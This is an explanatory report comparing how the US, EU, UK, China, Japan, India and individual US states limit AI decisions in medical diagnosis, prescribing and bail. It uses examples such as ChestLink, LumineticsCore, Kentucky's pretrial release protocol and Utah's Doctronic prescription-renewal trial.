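# How much countries let AI decide in medicine and criminal justice

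## What does it mean for an AI system to decide, and where can a limit be set?

Hospitals, pharmacies, police forces and courts use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to read scans, answer patients, draft documents and estimate who will miss a court date. Most legal systems let professionals consult such software, but they differ on which decisions, if any, it may make without a professional's approval. In 2026 the US state of Utah was testing software that renews prescriptions without a doctor, while China's drug regulator barred online sales platforms from using AI to review, approve or renew prescriptions (Sixth Tone, 2026). According to Bar and Bench's *Supreme Court releases draft regulations for use of AI in courts*, India's Supreme Court proposed rules that would allow AI for legal research, drafting and translation but forbid its use to decide cases or predict bail outcomes. Many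 American judges, by contrast, consult a computed prediction before they set bail.

Comparing countries' rules on AI decisions requires two terms. Autonomy is how far an AI system's output takes effect without a person deciding the case. A threshold is the point at which a law or regulator requires a person to take part, or bars AI altogether.

### Outputs and decisions

An AI system produces outputs, such as a score, a finding on an image or a draft letter. A decision changes someone's treatment or liberty. An output becomes a decision when a person acts on it, or when a rule or other software automatically attaches a consequence to it. Saying that a system "decides" is shorthand for the automatic case and does not imply that the system understands or intends anything.

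Kentucky's courts use the same formula to assess different defendants, but the rules for using the resulting score vary. The formula is the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which produces a risk score, a computed estimate of how likely a person is to reoffend, flee or miss a court date. APPR's *How the PSA Works* describes how it uses nine factors to predict three outcomes: a missed court date, a new arrest and a new arrest for violence. For some defendants, a judge weighs the score with everything else. Others are released before a judge hears of the case if they have a low or moderate score, a minor charge and a clean enough record.

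(Whether a points formula deserves the name AI is a live dispute. Warren, Ballard and Anderson (2026), in *An AI Taxonomy for Criminal Justice*, include even rule-based risk tools, partly because newer systems build on them. The question of who decides is the same either way.)

Medicine has a similar gap between output and decision. "No abnormality on this X-ray" is a finding, and what to do for the patient is a separate decision. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT scan even though the X-ray looks normal.

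### The range between a ban and a free hand

The strictest limit is a complete bar, under which no AI output may enter the decision. The next is *advisory use*, in which the system offers information or a recommendation and a person decides. Under *case-by-case approval*, the system decides, but a person must approve each decision before it takes effect. Under *sampled review*, decisions take effect at once and a person checks only some of them afterwards. An *unreviewed decision* takes effect and nobody routinely checks it. European data-protection law uses the term *solely automated decision* for one made without meaningful human involvement, and lawyers disagree about how much a person must do for a decision to fall outside that category.

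*Escalation* means that the system passes to a person any case it does not decide. It can accompany any arrangement in which the system acts alone on some cases. A hospital might let software close the easy cases without review and escalate the rest, so one product can be at two points of the range at once.

### A chest X-ray, step by step

Under a complete ban, a radiologist (a doctor who specialises in medical images) reads the X-ray and writes the report. The doctor who ordered the X-ray can question the result. If the radiologist misses a tumour, the radiologist and the hospital are held responsible.

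In advisory use, software marks a suspicious patch and the radiologist still reads the whole image. Overruling the software takes only a moment's thought, and Nash and colleagues note that the instructions for commercial radiology products typically leave the professional responsible for every resulting decision. The known hazard is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong.

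Under case-by-case approval, the software writes the finished report, such as "normal", and the radiologist signs or refuses to sign it. The UK currently allows AI to do no more than this. Its radiation regulations require an identified referrer, practitioner and operator for every imaging study, and Nash and colleagues interpret them as requiring a human operator to sign the final report. Whoever signs is responsible for any error, however brief their review.

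Suppose the hospital no longer requires a radiologist to sign reports on normal images. Under sampled review, the software issues those reports at once and radiologists later re-read a random selection. Nash and colleagues suggest such an audit because the usual check, comparing one radiologist's report with another's, is impossible when no radiologist has written one. The sample measures the error rate but protects few individual patients. If radiologists re-read one report in twenty, about nineteen in twenty of the software's misses will never be re-read. The ordering doctor becomes the main person who can stop a mistake, and can ask for a radiologist's reading in the workflow that Nash and colleagues propose. Responsibility for a missed tumour is unsettled, with some assigning it to the manufacturer and others to the hospital trust that installed the system.

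Without the audit, the reports would be decisions that no one reviews. The hospital would learn of misses from complaints and incident reports, which Nash and colleagues expect to be too few to rely on.

A product already exists for these last two arrangements. ChestLink, made by Oxipit, signs off X-rays with no abnormal findings and sends all others to a radiologist, according to Sectra's marketplace listing, *Oxipit CXR Autonomous AI*. The hospital decides, through its audit, whether a sample of ChestLink's reports is reviewed or none are.

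Much of the safety here comes from escalating cases to a radiologist, but this also keeps many healthy patients waiting. Nash and colleagues cite studies in which software tuned for this job caught more than 99% of abnormal X-rays, but recognised only 28% to 67% of normal ones as normal. Out of 100 healthy patients, between 33 and 72 would still wait for a radiologist. Looser tuning would reduce that number, but the software would miss more disease. The dangerous errors are abnormal X-rays that the software labels normal, because no radiologist sees them.

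### A bail hearing, step by step

At a bail hearing, a judge decides whether an accused person waits for trial at home or in jail, and on what conditions. In Kentucky, the process may begin with a phone call between court staff and a judge.

Under a complete bar, the judge considers the charge, the record and the lawyers' arguments without a computed score. The defence can ask for the decision to be reconsidered. Accountability for errors differs from that in a hospital because American law generally shields judges from damages claims over their rulings, so the remedy is a new ruling and seldom includes compensation.

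In advisory use, the judge also receives a score, but still makes the decision and issues the ruling under their own name. Utah State Courts state in *Utah Public Safety Assessment Frequently Asked Questions* that judges need not follow the tool's recommendation. Kentucky judges receive more information, according to Darcy (2026) in *Kentucky Pretrial Services Overview*: the police citation with its account of the charges, the risk scores with a recommendation, the defendant's Kentucky court history and any out-of-state record.

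Under case-by-case approval, software might draft the release order, including its conditions, but the order would bind nobody until a judge signed it. The judge would formally have the same power over the order and the same responsibility for it as before. In practice, the judge would start from a drafted order instead of a case file. That difference can be small, since the file in Kentucky already contains a recommendation.

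Under sampled review, the detention order would take effect at booking, and a judge would read a share of the orders the following week. A judge would correct a wrongful order in the sample only after the person had spent a week in jail, and would not review one outside the sample unless somebody complained. Sampling can be a reasonable way to monitor a system but a poor way to protect liberty, because a later correction can't undo the time already spent in jail.

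No American court in these sources lets software detain people without review, but Kentucky lets court employees release some people without contacting a judge. According to the Kentucky Court of Justice's *Pretrial Services* page, employees called pretrial specialists may do this under the Pre-Arraignment Release Protocol. To be eligible, a person must have a low or moderate risk score, no charge on an excluded list, and no earlier missed court date or breach of release conditions. The accused may decline an interview, but staff must still run the background check and risk assessment. *Pretrial Release Outcomes 1/1/2024* (Sturtevant, Garrison and Collins, 2025) reports 26,250 such releases, or 19.8% of the 132,709 pretrial interviews whose custody period ended between January 2024 and January 2025.

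Kentucky's release protocol is the nearest real case to an unreviewed decision at the bail stage, although people still handle every file. One specialist applies the assessment and another checks the criteria, but their job is to apply the protocol, not to weigh the case afresh. Discretion and responsibility have moved up to Kentucky's Supreme Court, which authorised the protocol, and no individual judge is responsible for a particular release.

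Escalation protects people only if somebody is free to take the case. Everyone who fails the criteria goes to a judge. Darcy gives the limit as 24 hours from booking and says that if staff can't reach a judge, they record their attempts, flag the file and try again at the next available time. The accused stays in jail meanwhile. Escalated X-rays also wait, in a country where an estimated 330,000 X-rays have gone more than 30 days without a report.

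ChestLink and the Kentucky protocol can each give only the lenient answer, "normal" or "release", without a professional, and they leave the serious answer to one. This limit protects different people in the two fields, even though it looks equally cautious in both. A wrong "normal" harms the patient, whereas a wrong release may harm a stranger, and every needless escalation burdens the accused.

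### How published scales divide the range

The American Medical Association (AMA), a doctors' organisation, maintains Current Procedural Terminology (CPT), the codes US doctors use to bill insurers. *CPT Appendix S*, whose definitions the CPT panel revised in May 2026, sorts medical AI into three classes. *Assistive* software presents clinically relevant data without deriving a score or category from it or drawing a conclusion. *Augmentative* software derives such a measure, for instance a risk score, which a doctor may then use. Both are advisory uses. *Autonomous* software interprets data independently and is divided into three levels.

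The label "autonomous" covers even software that only makes recommendations. At Level I the software recommends a diagnosis or treatment, and a doctor must use judgment to carry out the recommendation or reject it. This is case-by-case approval at most. At Level II the action goes ahead unless the doctor cancels it, and the doctor gets a reasonable opportunity to do so, perhaps through an alert. This puts Level II between case-by-case approval and sampled review. At Level III the software starts the action itself and continues unless a doctor intervenes. The doctor reviews how it performs, typically over many interventions, which resembles sampled review. The scale has no class for a decision that nobody oversees.

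ChestLink's level depends on which decision is being classified. It could be placed at Level I because the ordering doctor still decides what to do with the report, but it needs no person's approval to issue that report. A law that refers to "autonomous AI" without naming the decision is ambiguous for the same reason.

*Controversies in the Application of AI in Radiology* handles this better, with a scale based on what the radiologist does. At Level 2, the software separates normal from abnormal images and the radiologist validates the results. At Level 3, the software acts alone except in complex cases, which go to the radiologist for approval. At Level 4, there is no validation.

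For criminal justice, Warren and colleagues tag each tool as decision support only, human review required, or fully automated. These tags match advisory use and case-by-case approval well, but none is specific to sampled review, so a release system that a court audits every week could share a tag with one that nobody audits. Warren and colleagues also recommend that algorithms alone never determine guilt, sentence or charge, but they don't include pretrial release in that list.

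### Who can set a threshold

A device regulator judges products. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) assesses whether medical software is safe and effective for its maker's stated use, and can limit that use to advising a doctor. In the EU, a device that passes assessment gets a CE mark, which it needs before it can be sold.

Licensing boards decide which people may practise medicine and can discipline those who practise badly. It is not obvious how this power could apply to software that holds no licence.

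Insurers have influence because a hospital may lawfully use a system and still find that nobody will pay for its work. The AMA's classes are meant partly to help insurers match coverage to what the software does. The AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech* reports 43 billing codes classified under the scale, up from one in 2021. Most AI services start with temporary codes, which let doctors and insurers gather evidence before a permanent code follows.

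A legislature can ban a use of AI, require human oversight or lift a restriction. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which are permitted but must meet strict requirements. This category includes AI-based medical devices. Chambers' *Healthcare AI 2026* (2026) reports that a July 2026 amendment postponed the requirements to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. One way to lift a restriction is a regulatory sandbox, in which a government relaxes certain rules for a supervised, time-limited trial.

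Courts write rules for their own proceedings, as Kentucky's Supreme Court did for release and India's Supreme Court proposes to do for AI. They also decide who pays after harm occurs. By December 2026, EU countries must adopt a directive that extends strict liability, meaning liability without proof of fault, to software, so a manufacturer may face claims that were once made only against the doctor.

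These bodies decide different questions, so approval from one does not settle the others. ChestLink has a CE mark for reporting normal X-rays without a radiologist, but that certification does not affect the British rule on signatories, which concerns radiation and the people responsible for its use. In Utah's prescription trial, by contrast, state officials waived licensing law through a sandbox, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which had not been consulted, asked for an immediate suspension, and the state refused, according to The Next Web's *Utah let an AI renew prescriptions without a doctor*. It was still unsettled whether the software also needed FDA clearance when Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, argued that it met the agency's own definition of a device.

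In practice, the limit that applies is the strictest one that someone is both able and willing to enforce. Utah's board, for example, objected but had no veto, and the FDA had said nothing in public. A country's written rules can therefore be stricter or looser than practice in its hospitals and courts.

| Decision | More room for AI | Less room for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting a normal chest X-ray | EU certification covers reports without a radiologist | UK rules require a human signatory |
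| Renewing a prescription | Utah is testing automated renewals | China bars online platforms from using AI for renewals |
| Releasing an accused person | Kentucky frees some by score, charge and record, without a judge | India's draft would bar AI from predicting bail outcomes |
| Judging a case | India's draft would allow AI for research and drafting | The same draft would bar AI from deciding the case |

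## May AI make a diagnosis without a doctor?

Some countries let AI answer a few narrow diagnostic questions without a doctor, but none of the five jurisdictions below lets it diagnose illness in general. In the United States, a family doctor's office can photograph a diabetic patient's eyes and give the patient a result that no eye specialist has seen. A British skin-cancer service can let software decide that a mole is not cancerous. But British hospitals must have a person sign the report on a normal chest X-ray, and in China a doctor must make the final diagnosis.

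| Jurisdiction | May software issue a result without a doctor? | Main source of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes, for tasks the FDA has authorised | Device law, plus state law on medical practice |
| European Union | Yes, for certified products, where national rules leave room | Device certification, then each country's practice rules |
| United Kingdom | Yes for photographs of skin, no for X-rays | Radiation regulations |
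| China | No | Rules on medical practice |
| Japan | No | The law that reserves medicine to doctors |

### Three products that work alone

The oldest of these products screens for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina's blood vessels that can cause blindness but is treatable if found early. The FDA authorised it in April 2018 as IDx-DR, and its maker, Digital Diagnostics, now sells it as LumineticsCore. It was the first device the agency allowed to give a screening result without a clinician interpreting the image. The approval covers people aged 22 or over who have diabetes but no previous diagnosis of retinopathy. A staff member photographs the patient's retinas. Patients go to an eye specialist if the software detects more than mild disease or if the photographs are too poor to analyse. Otherwise, they return for another test in twelve months.

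Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues tested the system on 900 patients at ten sites (*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices*, 2018). They judged its results against a specialist reading centre's grades of more detailed images of the same eyes. By the FDA's count, 819 patients had complete results, and 198 of them had more than mild disease. The software caught 173 of those (87.4%) and missed 25. It correctly cleared 556 of the other 621 (89.5%). So about one in 23 of the people it cleared should have seen a specialist.

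Two things make this many misses easier to accept in a device that works alone. First, retinopathy usually advances slowly, so a patient who returns on time has another chance to be diagnosed a year later. The FDA excluded patients for whom a year is too long to wait, such as pregnant women and people who already have blurred vision. Second, the alternative is often no examination at all. The FDA noted in 2018 that about half of Americans with diabetes did not see an eye doctor every year. The authorisation has no expiry date. The agency has since cleared two competitors, EyeArt and AEYE-DS, for the same task, and US doctors have a billing code for it.

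ChestLink, the software that signs off normal chest X-rays, makes the opposite trade-off, missing very little but clearing few people. *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (Plesner et al., 2023) tested it on X-rays of 1,529 patients from four Danish hospitals. The software flagged 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal images, or 99.1%, whereas the radiologists' original reports had picked up about 72%. This comparison flatters the software, because it also flagged 309 of the 429 normal images, and a reader who calls nearly everything abnormal will seldom miss anything. It could have reported the other 120 normal images on its own, about one in thirteen of the total. That share would be higher at a clinic that X-rays mostly healthy people. ChestLink is still on sale in Europe in 2026.

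DERM, made by the British company Skin Analytics, classifies skin lesions from photographs taken through a magnifying lens on a smartphone. Its categories include melanoma, other cancers, precancerous growths and harmless moles. In May 2025 the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the National Health Service (NHS) on what to use, conditionally recommended it for three years while hospitals gather evidence. The recommendation covers adults whom a doctor has already referred urgently for suspected skin cancer. DERM may clear harmless lesions without a dermatologist. Suspicious lesions go to a specialist, as do those it cannot assess properly, such as lesions under a nail or thick hair.

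An early test by Phillips, Marsden and colleagues (2019), in *Assessment of Accuracy of an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm to Detect Melanoma in Images of Skin Lesions*, included 514 patients. When the cut-off was set so that the software missed no melanoma in the iPhone photographs, it correctly cleared 64.8% of the lesions that were not melanoma. Because the cut-off came from the same data, this result does not show that the software would catch every melanoma in new patients. The test also covered only melanoma, while a clinic needs to find the more common skin cancers as well. NICE expected DERM to roughly halve the number of urgent referrals that dermatologists see, and it asked for better evidence on black and brown skin.

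Like ChestLink, LumineticsCore and DERM act without a doctor only when they give a patient the all-clear, so the accuracy figures for all three depend heavily on what counts as an all-clear. LumineticsCore does not check for glaucoma, and DERM assesses only the mole in the photograph, not the one beside it. A specialist might have noticed glaucoma or a problem with the second mole, but trials that test a product only on its target disease do not count these missed conditions.

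### The American test: can a clinician check the reasons?

US law treats software that reads medical images as a device, even if the software explains its results, so its maker needs the FDA's permission to sell it. Far more programs work with notes, laboratory results and prescriptions. Congress excluded some of these from the definition of a device in 2016, and *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the FDA's current guidance on which ones.

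The exclusion has four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace. It must work with medical information about a patient or with general medical information. It must support a health professional or make recommendations to one. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that the maker does not intend the professional to "rely primarily" on it. Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software* reproduces the statutory wording of this last condition. The FDA regulates any program that fails a condition, and Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls such programs "device" decision support.

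A program that suggests a blood thinner can stay outside device regulation if it displays the guideline, the patient's kidney results and the other facts behind the suggestion, because a doctor can check those and disagree. But if a program warns an emergency team that a patient will collapse within minutes, the team has no time to check anything. The 2026 guidance deals with this urgency under the fourth condition rather than the third, as earlier guidance did, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). Software for time-critical decisions is still likely to need FDA review, although the agency still has not defined "time-critical".

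The information a doctor must be able to review is limited. Frier Levitt, a law firm, lists the recommended disclosures as the intended use, the patient population, the required inputs and a plain-language account of how the maker developed and validated the algorithm. The National Law Review adds patient-specific context. These disclosures need not explain why a neural network gave a particular answer for a particular patient, and even developers struggle to interpret such a network's internal calculations. A doctor may therefore know that a model performed well in a similar hospital and still have no good way to tell whether it is wrong about the current patient.

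Previously, a program outside device regulation had to give a list of treatment recommendations. The most important change in the new guidance is to allow a single one. Hooper Lundy, another law firm, explains that the FDA will not enforce device rules against a program that offers one clinically appropriate recommendation, as long as it meets the other conditions. The doctor still decides, so this remains advisory use. But a doctor can accept a single suggestion with one click and less thought than choosing from a list requires, which moves the software close to case-by-case approval without any regulator testing it.

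FDA Commissioner Marty Makary presented the revision as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation" in AI. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) points out that the guidance does not specifically mention AI and that the agency issued it on January 6 without asking for public comment, which is unusual for changes of this size.

None of this bans autonomous diagnosis. A maker who wants no clinician involved has to submit evidence to the FDA, as the maker of LumineticsCore did. If a clinician can check the software's reasons, the maker may not need permission. Covington notes that the guidance does not address software that patients use themselves. Outside the US, too, much diagnosis by software happens without device approval. *One tool, many rulebooks* (AuntMinnieEurope, 2026) reports that clinicians already use general-purpose language models,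 without a CE mark or formal validation, to draft radiology reports and suggest possible diagnoses.

### When an approved device meets a rule about doctors

ChestLink's CE mark does not override the British requirement for a human signature. That requirement comes from the Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations 2017, under which employers must ensure that each exposure gets a recorded clinical evaluation, meaning an interpretation of the image and its implications.

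The rule covers only procedures that use radiation. Photographing a mole uses none, so DERM may clear a patient in a country where ChestLink may not. This difference does not seem to reflect a judgement about danger, since a missed melanoma can kill just as a missed lung tumour can. The best defence of the rule is that X-rays carry a small risk, so nobody should receive a dose unless someone competent uses the image. The drafters had little reason in 2017 to consider whether a validated program could count as competent.

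The same problem arises in the EU, because the UK regulations are based on a 2013 EU directive on radiation safety. The directive lists clinical evaluation of the outcome among a medical practitioner's responsibilities, so an EU hospital that buys ChestLink has to find out how its country put the directive into law. The AI Act's oversight duty may restrict autonomous products further, depending on what "oversight" turns out to require.

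Some countries reach the same result through the general law on who may practise medicine. Japan's AI Promotion Act contains no binding obligations, AuntMinnieEurope reports, but the Medical Practitioners' Act allows only doctors to practise medicine. In a December 2018 notice, the health ministry explained that under this law an AI program supports the doctor, who makes the final judgement and is responsible for it. An autonomous eye test could pass Japan's device review and still need a doctor to adopt its result.

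Device classes do little to predict these outcomes. ICT&health's *How the world regulates AI in health* (2026) describes most American AI devices as Class II, a moderate-risk category, and most Chinese ones as Class III, the highest. Japan puts many imaging tools in the top two of its four classes. A higher class means more evidence and a longer review, but it doesn't settle whether a doctor must read the image after the AI does.

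Tuberculosis screening is a well-known exception to the human reading of chest X-rays. In 2021 the World Health Organization (WHO) recommended that software may replace human readers when health services screen people aged 15 and over for the disease. *Innovation in Artificial Intelligence Medical Regulatory and Governance* (Chen and Wang, 2024) calls this a breakthrough, because regulators elsewhere mostly treat AI as an assistant whose reading a doctor must confirm by signature. Replacing human readers is easier to justify here than in a British hospital, because the question is narrow, a laboratory test follows any positive result, and many of the places the WHO had in mind have hardly any radiologists. Software that looks only for tuberculosis can leave a tumour unreported, but that is more acceptable in a screening programme than in a hospital investigating a smoker's cough.

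### China's August 2026 guidelines

China published its newest statement on AI and diagnosis, the science ministry's *Ethical Guidelines for AI Medical Imaging Research* (人工智能医学影像研究伦理指引), on August 27, 2026 (Liu 2026, *From Advocating Principles to Detailed Guidance*). The medical branch of the national science and technology ethics committee drafted the guidelines. They cover AI that analyses X-rays, CT, MRI, ultrasound and similar scans, from basic research through clinical trials to the transfer of a product into hospitals.

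The central passage, under the principle of respect for human agency, limits AI to an auxiliary role in decisions. A doctor must draw up the final diagnosis and treatment plan, combining professional knowledge with the patient's particular circumstances, so that humans keep ultimate control of medical care and responsibility for it. Patients have a right to know the AI's role, risks and limits, and should be able to decide whether to accept AI-assisted diagnosis or treatment. The right to refuse is more unusual, since many rules on human oversight give only the doctor power over the software.

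The text also includes technical demands that support the doctor's role. Developers should explain "black box" algorithms well enough for doctors and regulators to understand and trust the output. They should test models across different machines, hospitals and populations. Ethics committees should keep checking for declining performance after a model goes into use. The text sets no minimum accuracy, only an "appropriate" standard, and lists no penalties. It covers research and its translation into practice, so it does not by itself govern every scan in Chinese hospitals.

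Xinhua's *China issues ethical guidelines for AI medical imaging* (2026) summarised the rule as a ban on using AI outputs as final diagnoses. That wording is closer to the health authorities' older *Management Standards for AI-Assisted Diagnosis Technology* (2017), which barred AI output from serving as the final clinical diagnosis. The 2017 standard also required at least two doctors, each with five or more years of relevant experience, to make the decision and issue the opinion. That requirement appears to have lapsed. A 2022 notice, which Inner Mongolia's health commission (2022) forwarded to its hospitals, repealed a package of 2017 standards for restricted technologies, and the only AI on the replacement list is robotic surgery. If so, China now requires one doctor instead of two experienced ones, though its public language has hardly changed.

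China explicitly prohibits AI from replacing a health professional in diagnosis or treatment, according to Chambers, which traces part of the prohibition to the 2022 rules on online medical services. Yet Chinese device law allows software that produces diagnoses autonomously to be approved as a Class III device, which requires additional clinical trials. Software that offers only clinical support can qualify for Class II. A company could obtain Class III approval and find that a doctor must still determine the diagnosis. Chambers notes that many companies label their products assistive because approval comes sooner. A draft security guide for healthcare AI, open for comment until June 2026, would also keep physicians as the decision-makers, according to Lexis China.

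(A second August document may exist. ITA's *Newsletter Healthcare* (2026), from the Italian trade agency's Beijing office, briefly describes guidelines from the National Health Commission that require clinical validation before software may assist in diagnosis, along with disclosure to patients.)

A doctor's final say is a stronger safeguard when the doctor is able to judge the software's findings. *AI Diagnosis and Treatment, Part One* (Yang, 2026) reports on a visit to Zhujiang Hospital in Guangzhou, where software marks a suspected brain haemorrhage within ten seconds and the doctor on duty then examines the scan and can dispute the finding. The head of the imaging department called the software a magnifying glass and an alarm, and credited it with cutting missed lung nodules by about 18%, but did not say how the hospital measured this. In Ju County, Shandong, a township doctor saw nothing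 wrong on an elderly patient's CT scan, but software at the county hospital found a nodule three millimetres across, and the patient had surgery.

Five Chinese government bodies aim to make AI assistance with diagnosis and treatment broadly universal in community and village clinics by 2030, according to Xinhua's *Chinese authorities call for broader AI application in health sector* (2025). China has one of the firmest rules against autonomous diagnosis, but it may soon also have some of the heaviest use of AI advice, much of it by doctors with less specialist training than the experts the software's developers could consult.

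### Sweden removes one of two readers

Breast screening can reduce human involvement without ending it, because in many programmes two radiologists read each mammogram independently. They or their colleagues settle disagreements. Even with double reading, radiologists miss cancers. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites detection rates of about 70% to 72% in the German double-reading programme between 2011 and 2016.

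The Swedish trial, called MASAI, randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard reading by two radiologists or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists to inspect. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. At least one radiologist therefore read every mammogram, and the software never cleared a woman by itself.

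*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) reports interim results for the first 80,033 women. There were 46,345 readings in the AI group and 83,231 in the group with standard double reading, a reduction of 44%, or about 1.2 readings per woman instead of 2.1. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The false alarm rate was 1.5% in both groups.

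The full results came in January 2026. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, by Gommers and colleagues, reported that screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI support and 73.8% without it, again with no increase in false alarms. The rest were interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings, often because a woman has found a lump.

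The percentage that rose by nearly seven points is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. It can rise because screening misses fewer dangerous cancers, or because it finds more slow-growing ones that might never have caused trouble. Interval cancers are the better test of the first explanation. They were 12% less common in the AI group, but that difference was not statistically significant. The trial is good evidence that one radiologist with this software does no worse than two without it, but weaker evidence that women come to less harm.

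The trial also cannot show how much of the benefit came from sorting the women by risk and how much from the marks on the images, since the AI group received both. A hospital that used the sorting without the marks would be using a different system from the one tested. Even the mammograms labelled low-risk were read by one radiologist, so the trial did not test AI working without a doctor.

Another study, ScreenTrustCAD, added AI without removing a reader. Two radiologists read the mammograms without seeing the AI's results, and the software could send a woman's case to their joint discussion even if neither had flagged it. This can catch extra cancers but saves no reading time. Sweden's approach does save time, but a screening programme can use it only if its rules permit a single reader. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*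 explains that Germany's programme requires two independent radiologists for each mammogram. Germany would have to change that rule before any clinic could adopt the Swedish method.

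## May AI prescribe, treat or refuse care without a clinician?

In late 2026, governments still almost never let AI prescribe, treat or refuse care without a clinician, but Utah has signed a contract that would eventually let software renew prescriptions for chronic illnesses without a doctor reviewing them first. China and India forbid software to prescribe at all. A clinic in Saudi Arabia let software plan treatment, but a doctor had to sign each plan. Within the United States, Illinois bars AI from conducting therapy, and California bars insurers from letting software refuse care as medically unnecessary.

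### What Utah waived

An American prescription covers a fixed number of refills, and a prescriber has to authorise more when they run out. Doctronic, a company that offers free AI health chats and $39 video visits with doctors, proposed that its software authorise these renewals instead. It argued that this would improve access to care, since all but five of Utah's counties are short of primary care doctors in at least part of the county, and people who can't get a renewal may stop taking their medicine. State officials made much the same argument in the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), when they launched a trial of the software on January 6, 2026.

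Utah law reserves this work for licensed professionals. But in 2024 the legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can temporarily waive a rule for one company if the agency responsible for that rule also signs. For Doctronic, that agency was the Division of Professional Licensing. The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. Despite the word "draft" in the title, the parties signed it in October 2025.

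Under the agreement, the software may authorise a pharmacist to renew a Utah resident's prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, and the Division will not pursue the company for practising without a licence. The Division also promises not to enforce its conduct rules against a doctor whose only part in a renewal is being named as the prescriber. Every renewal carries a doctor's name, so once doctors stop approving renewals in advance, a patient could collect pills under the name of a doctor who never saw the request. In its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says the licensing standards for these doctors are "untouched", which is hard to reconcile with the agreement.

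The waiver covers only state licensing. Patients can still sue, federal law still applies, and either side can end the arrangement at any time.

### From request to renewal

The patient opens an account, acknowledges a notice that the service is AI, and proves their identity through an outside verification company. They photograph the pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug and dose, checks that the names match, and queries Surescripts, a network that holds patients' prescription records. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, the case goes to a doctor.

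The software then asks what the drug is for and whether it is working, and about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent changes in health and any blood tests that were due. It compares the answers with clinical guidelines. If a renewal looks appropriate, the prescription goes to the pharmacy labelled as AI-generated; if not, a doctor takes over the case. A pharmacist with doubts about a prescription can refer it to a Doctronic doctor. The patient can ask for a doctor at any point and can get only a limited number of renewals before seeing a clinician. The service costs $4, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026).

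So the software, like ChestLink, may give only favourable answers without a clinician. It can renew a prescription but can't make the final decision to refuse a renewal on medical grounds. But a wrong approval can keep someone on a drug that has begun to damage their kidneys.

The software may never receive the blood test result that would show the kidney damage. Surescripts records what a pharmacy dispensed, while a full medical record also includes test results, diagnoses and notes from recent visits. In a *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered whether to make Doctronic obtain the full record, and acknowledged the problem of working without it. Emergency doctors and pharmacists often lack the full record too, but an emergency doctor can at least examine the patient, and a pharmacist may know them. Missing records matter most for long-term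 illness, which is what Doctronic's service is for.

The office still decided against a strict requirement. By one estimate, 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, so a strict rule could exclude many of the people the trial is supposed to help. The office recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or accept a free video visit, and that it write down the reason when they decline.

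### Which drugs?

News reports give the number of drugs as 190, 191 or 192, and each figure can be correct for a different date. The list attached to the agreement has 192 entries. The state later removed flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and a headache remedy containing the barbiturate butalbital, leaving 190. The figure of 191 fits the period between the two removals, when the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, recorded one removal.

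Most drugs on the list are familiar long-term medicines, such as blood pressure tablets, statins, inhalers, antidepressants and contraceptives. Some, like ibuprofen and vitamin E, are available without a prescription. The list leaves out controlled substances, injections and short courses of antibiotics. The software is not allowed to start a patient on a drug or change a dose.

The memo also says the list excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. That is hard to accept, because the memo gives metformin, a diabetes drug on the list, as an example of a medicine for which kidney tests are relevant, and it proposes blood-test requirements for several other listed drugs. For the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, it proposes questions about bleeding before each refill, a doctor's visit at about day 90 and further reviews twice a year. It would stop the software from renewing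 short courses of prednisone and similar steroids.

The list also includes donepezil and memantine, which treat Alzheimer's disease. The process relies on patients to report side effects and recent illness, so it seems poorly suited to people with failing memories unless a carer helps them answer.

### Three phases

Doctronic is supposed to get more freedom to renew prescriptions as evidence accumulates. In phase one, a doctor reviews each renewal before it reaches the pharmacy, which is case-by-case approval. In phase two, each renewal goes out at once and a doctor reviews it afterwards. Phase three moves to sampled review, in which doctors review 5–10% of renewals each month, with a quarterly analysis of escalated cases.

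For phase two, the agreement requires doctors to review every decision for the next 1,000 patients, and the state described the phase in similar terms in April. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* instead describes it as a check of 10% of cases, which would mean about 100 reviews rather than 1,000.

Phase one has caused similar confusion. Under the agreement as signed, it covered the first 250 patients in total, but by January 14, Hooper Lundy's *Utah Launches Nation's First State-Approved AI Prescription Refill Program* (2026) was already describing 250 prescriptions in each drug class. The state has since amended the agreement so that each class advances separately after 250 prescriptions, and only with the office's approval.

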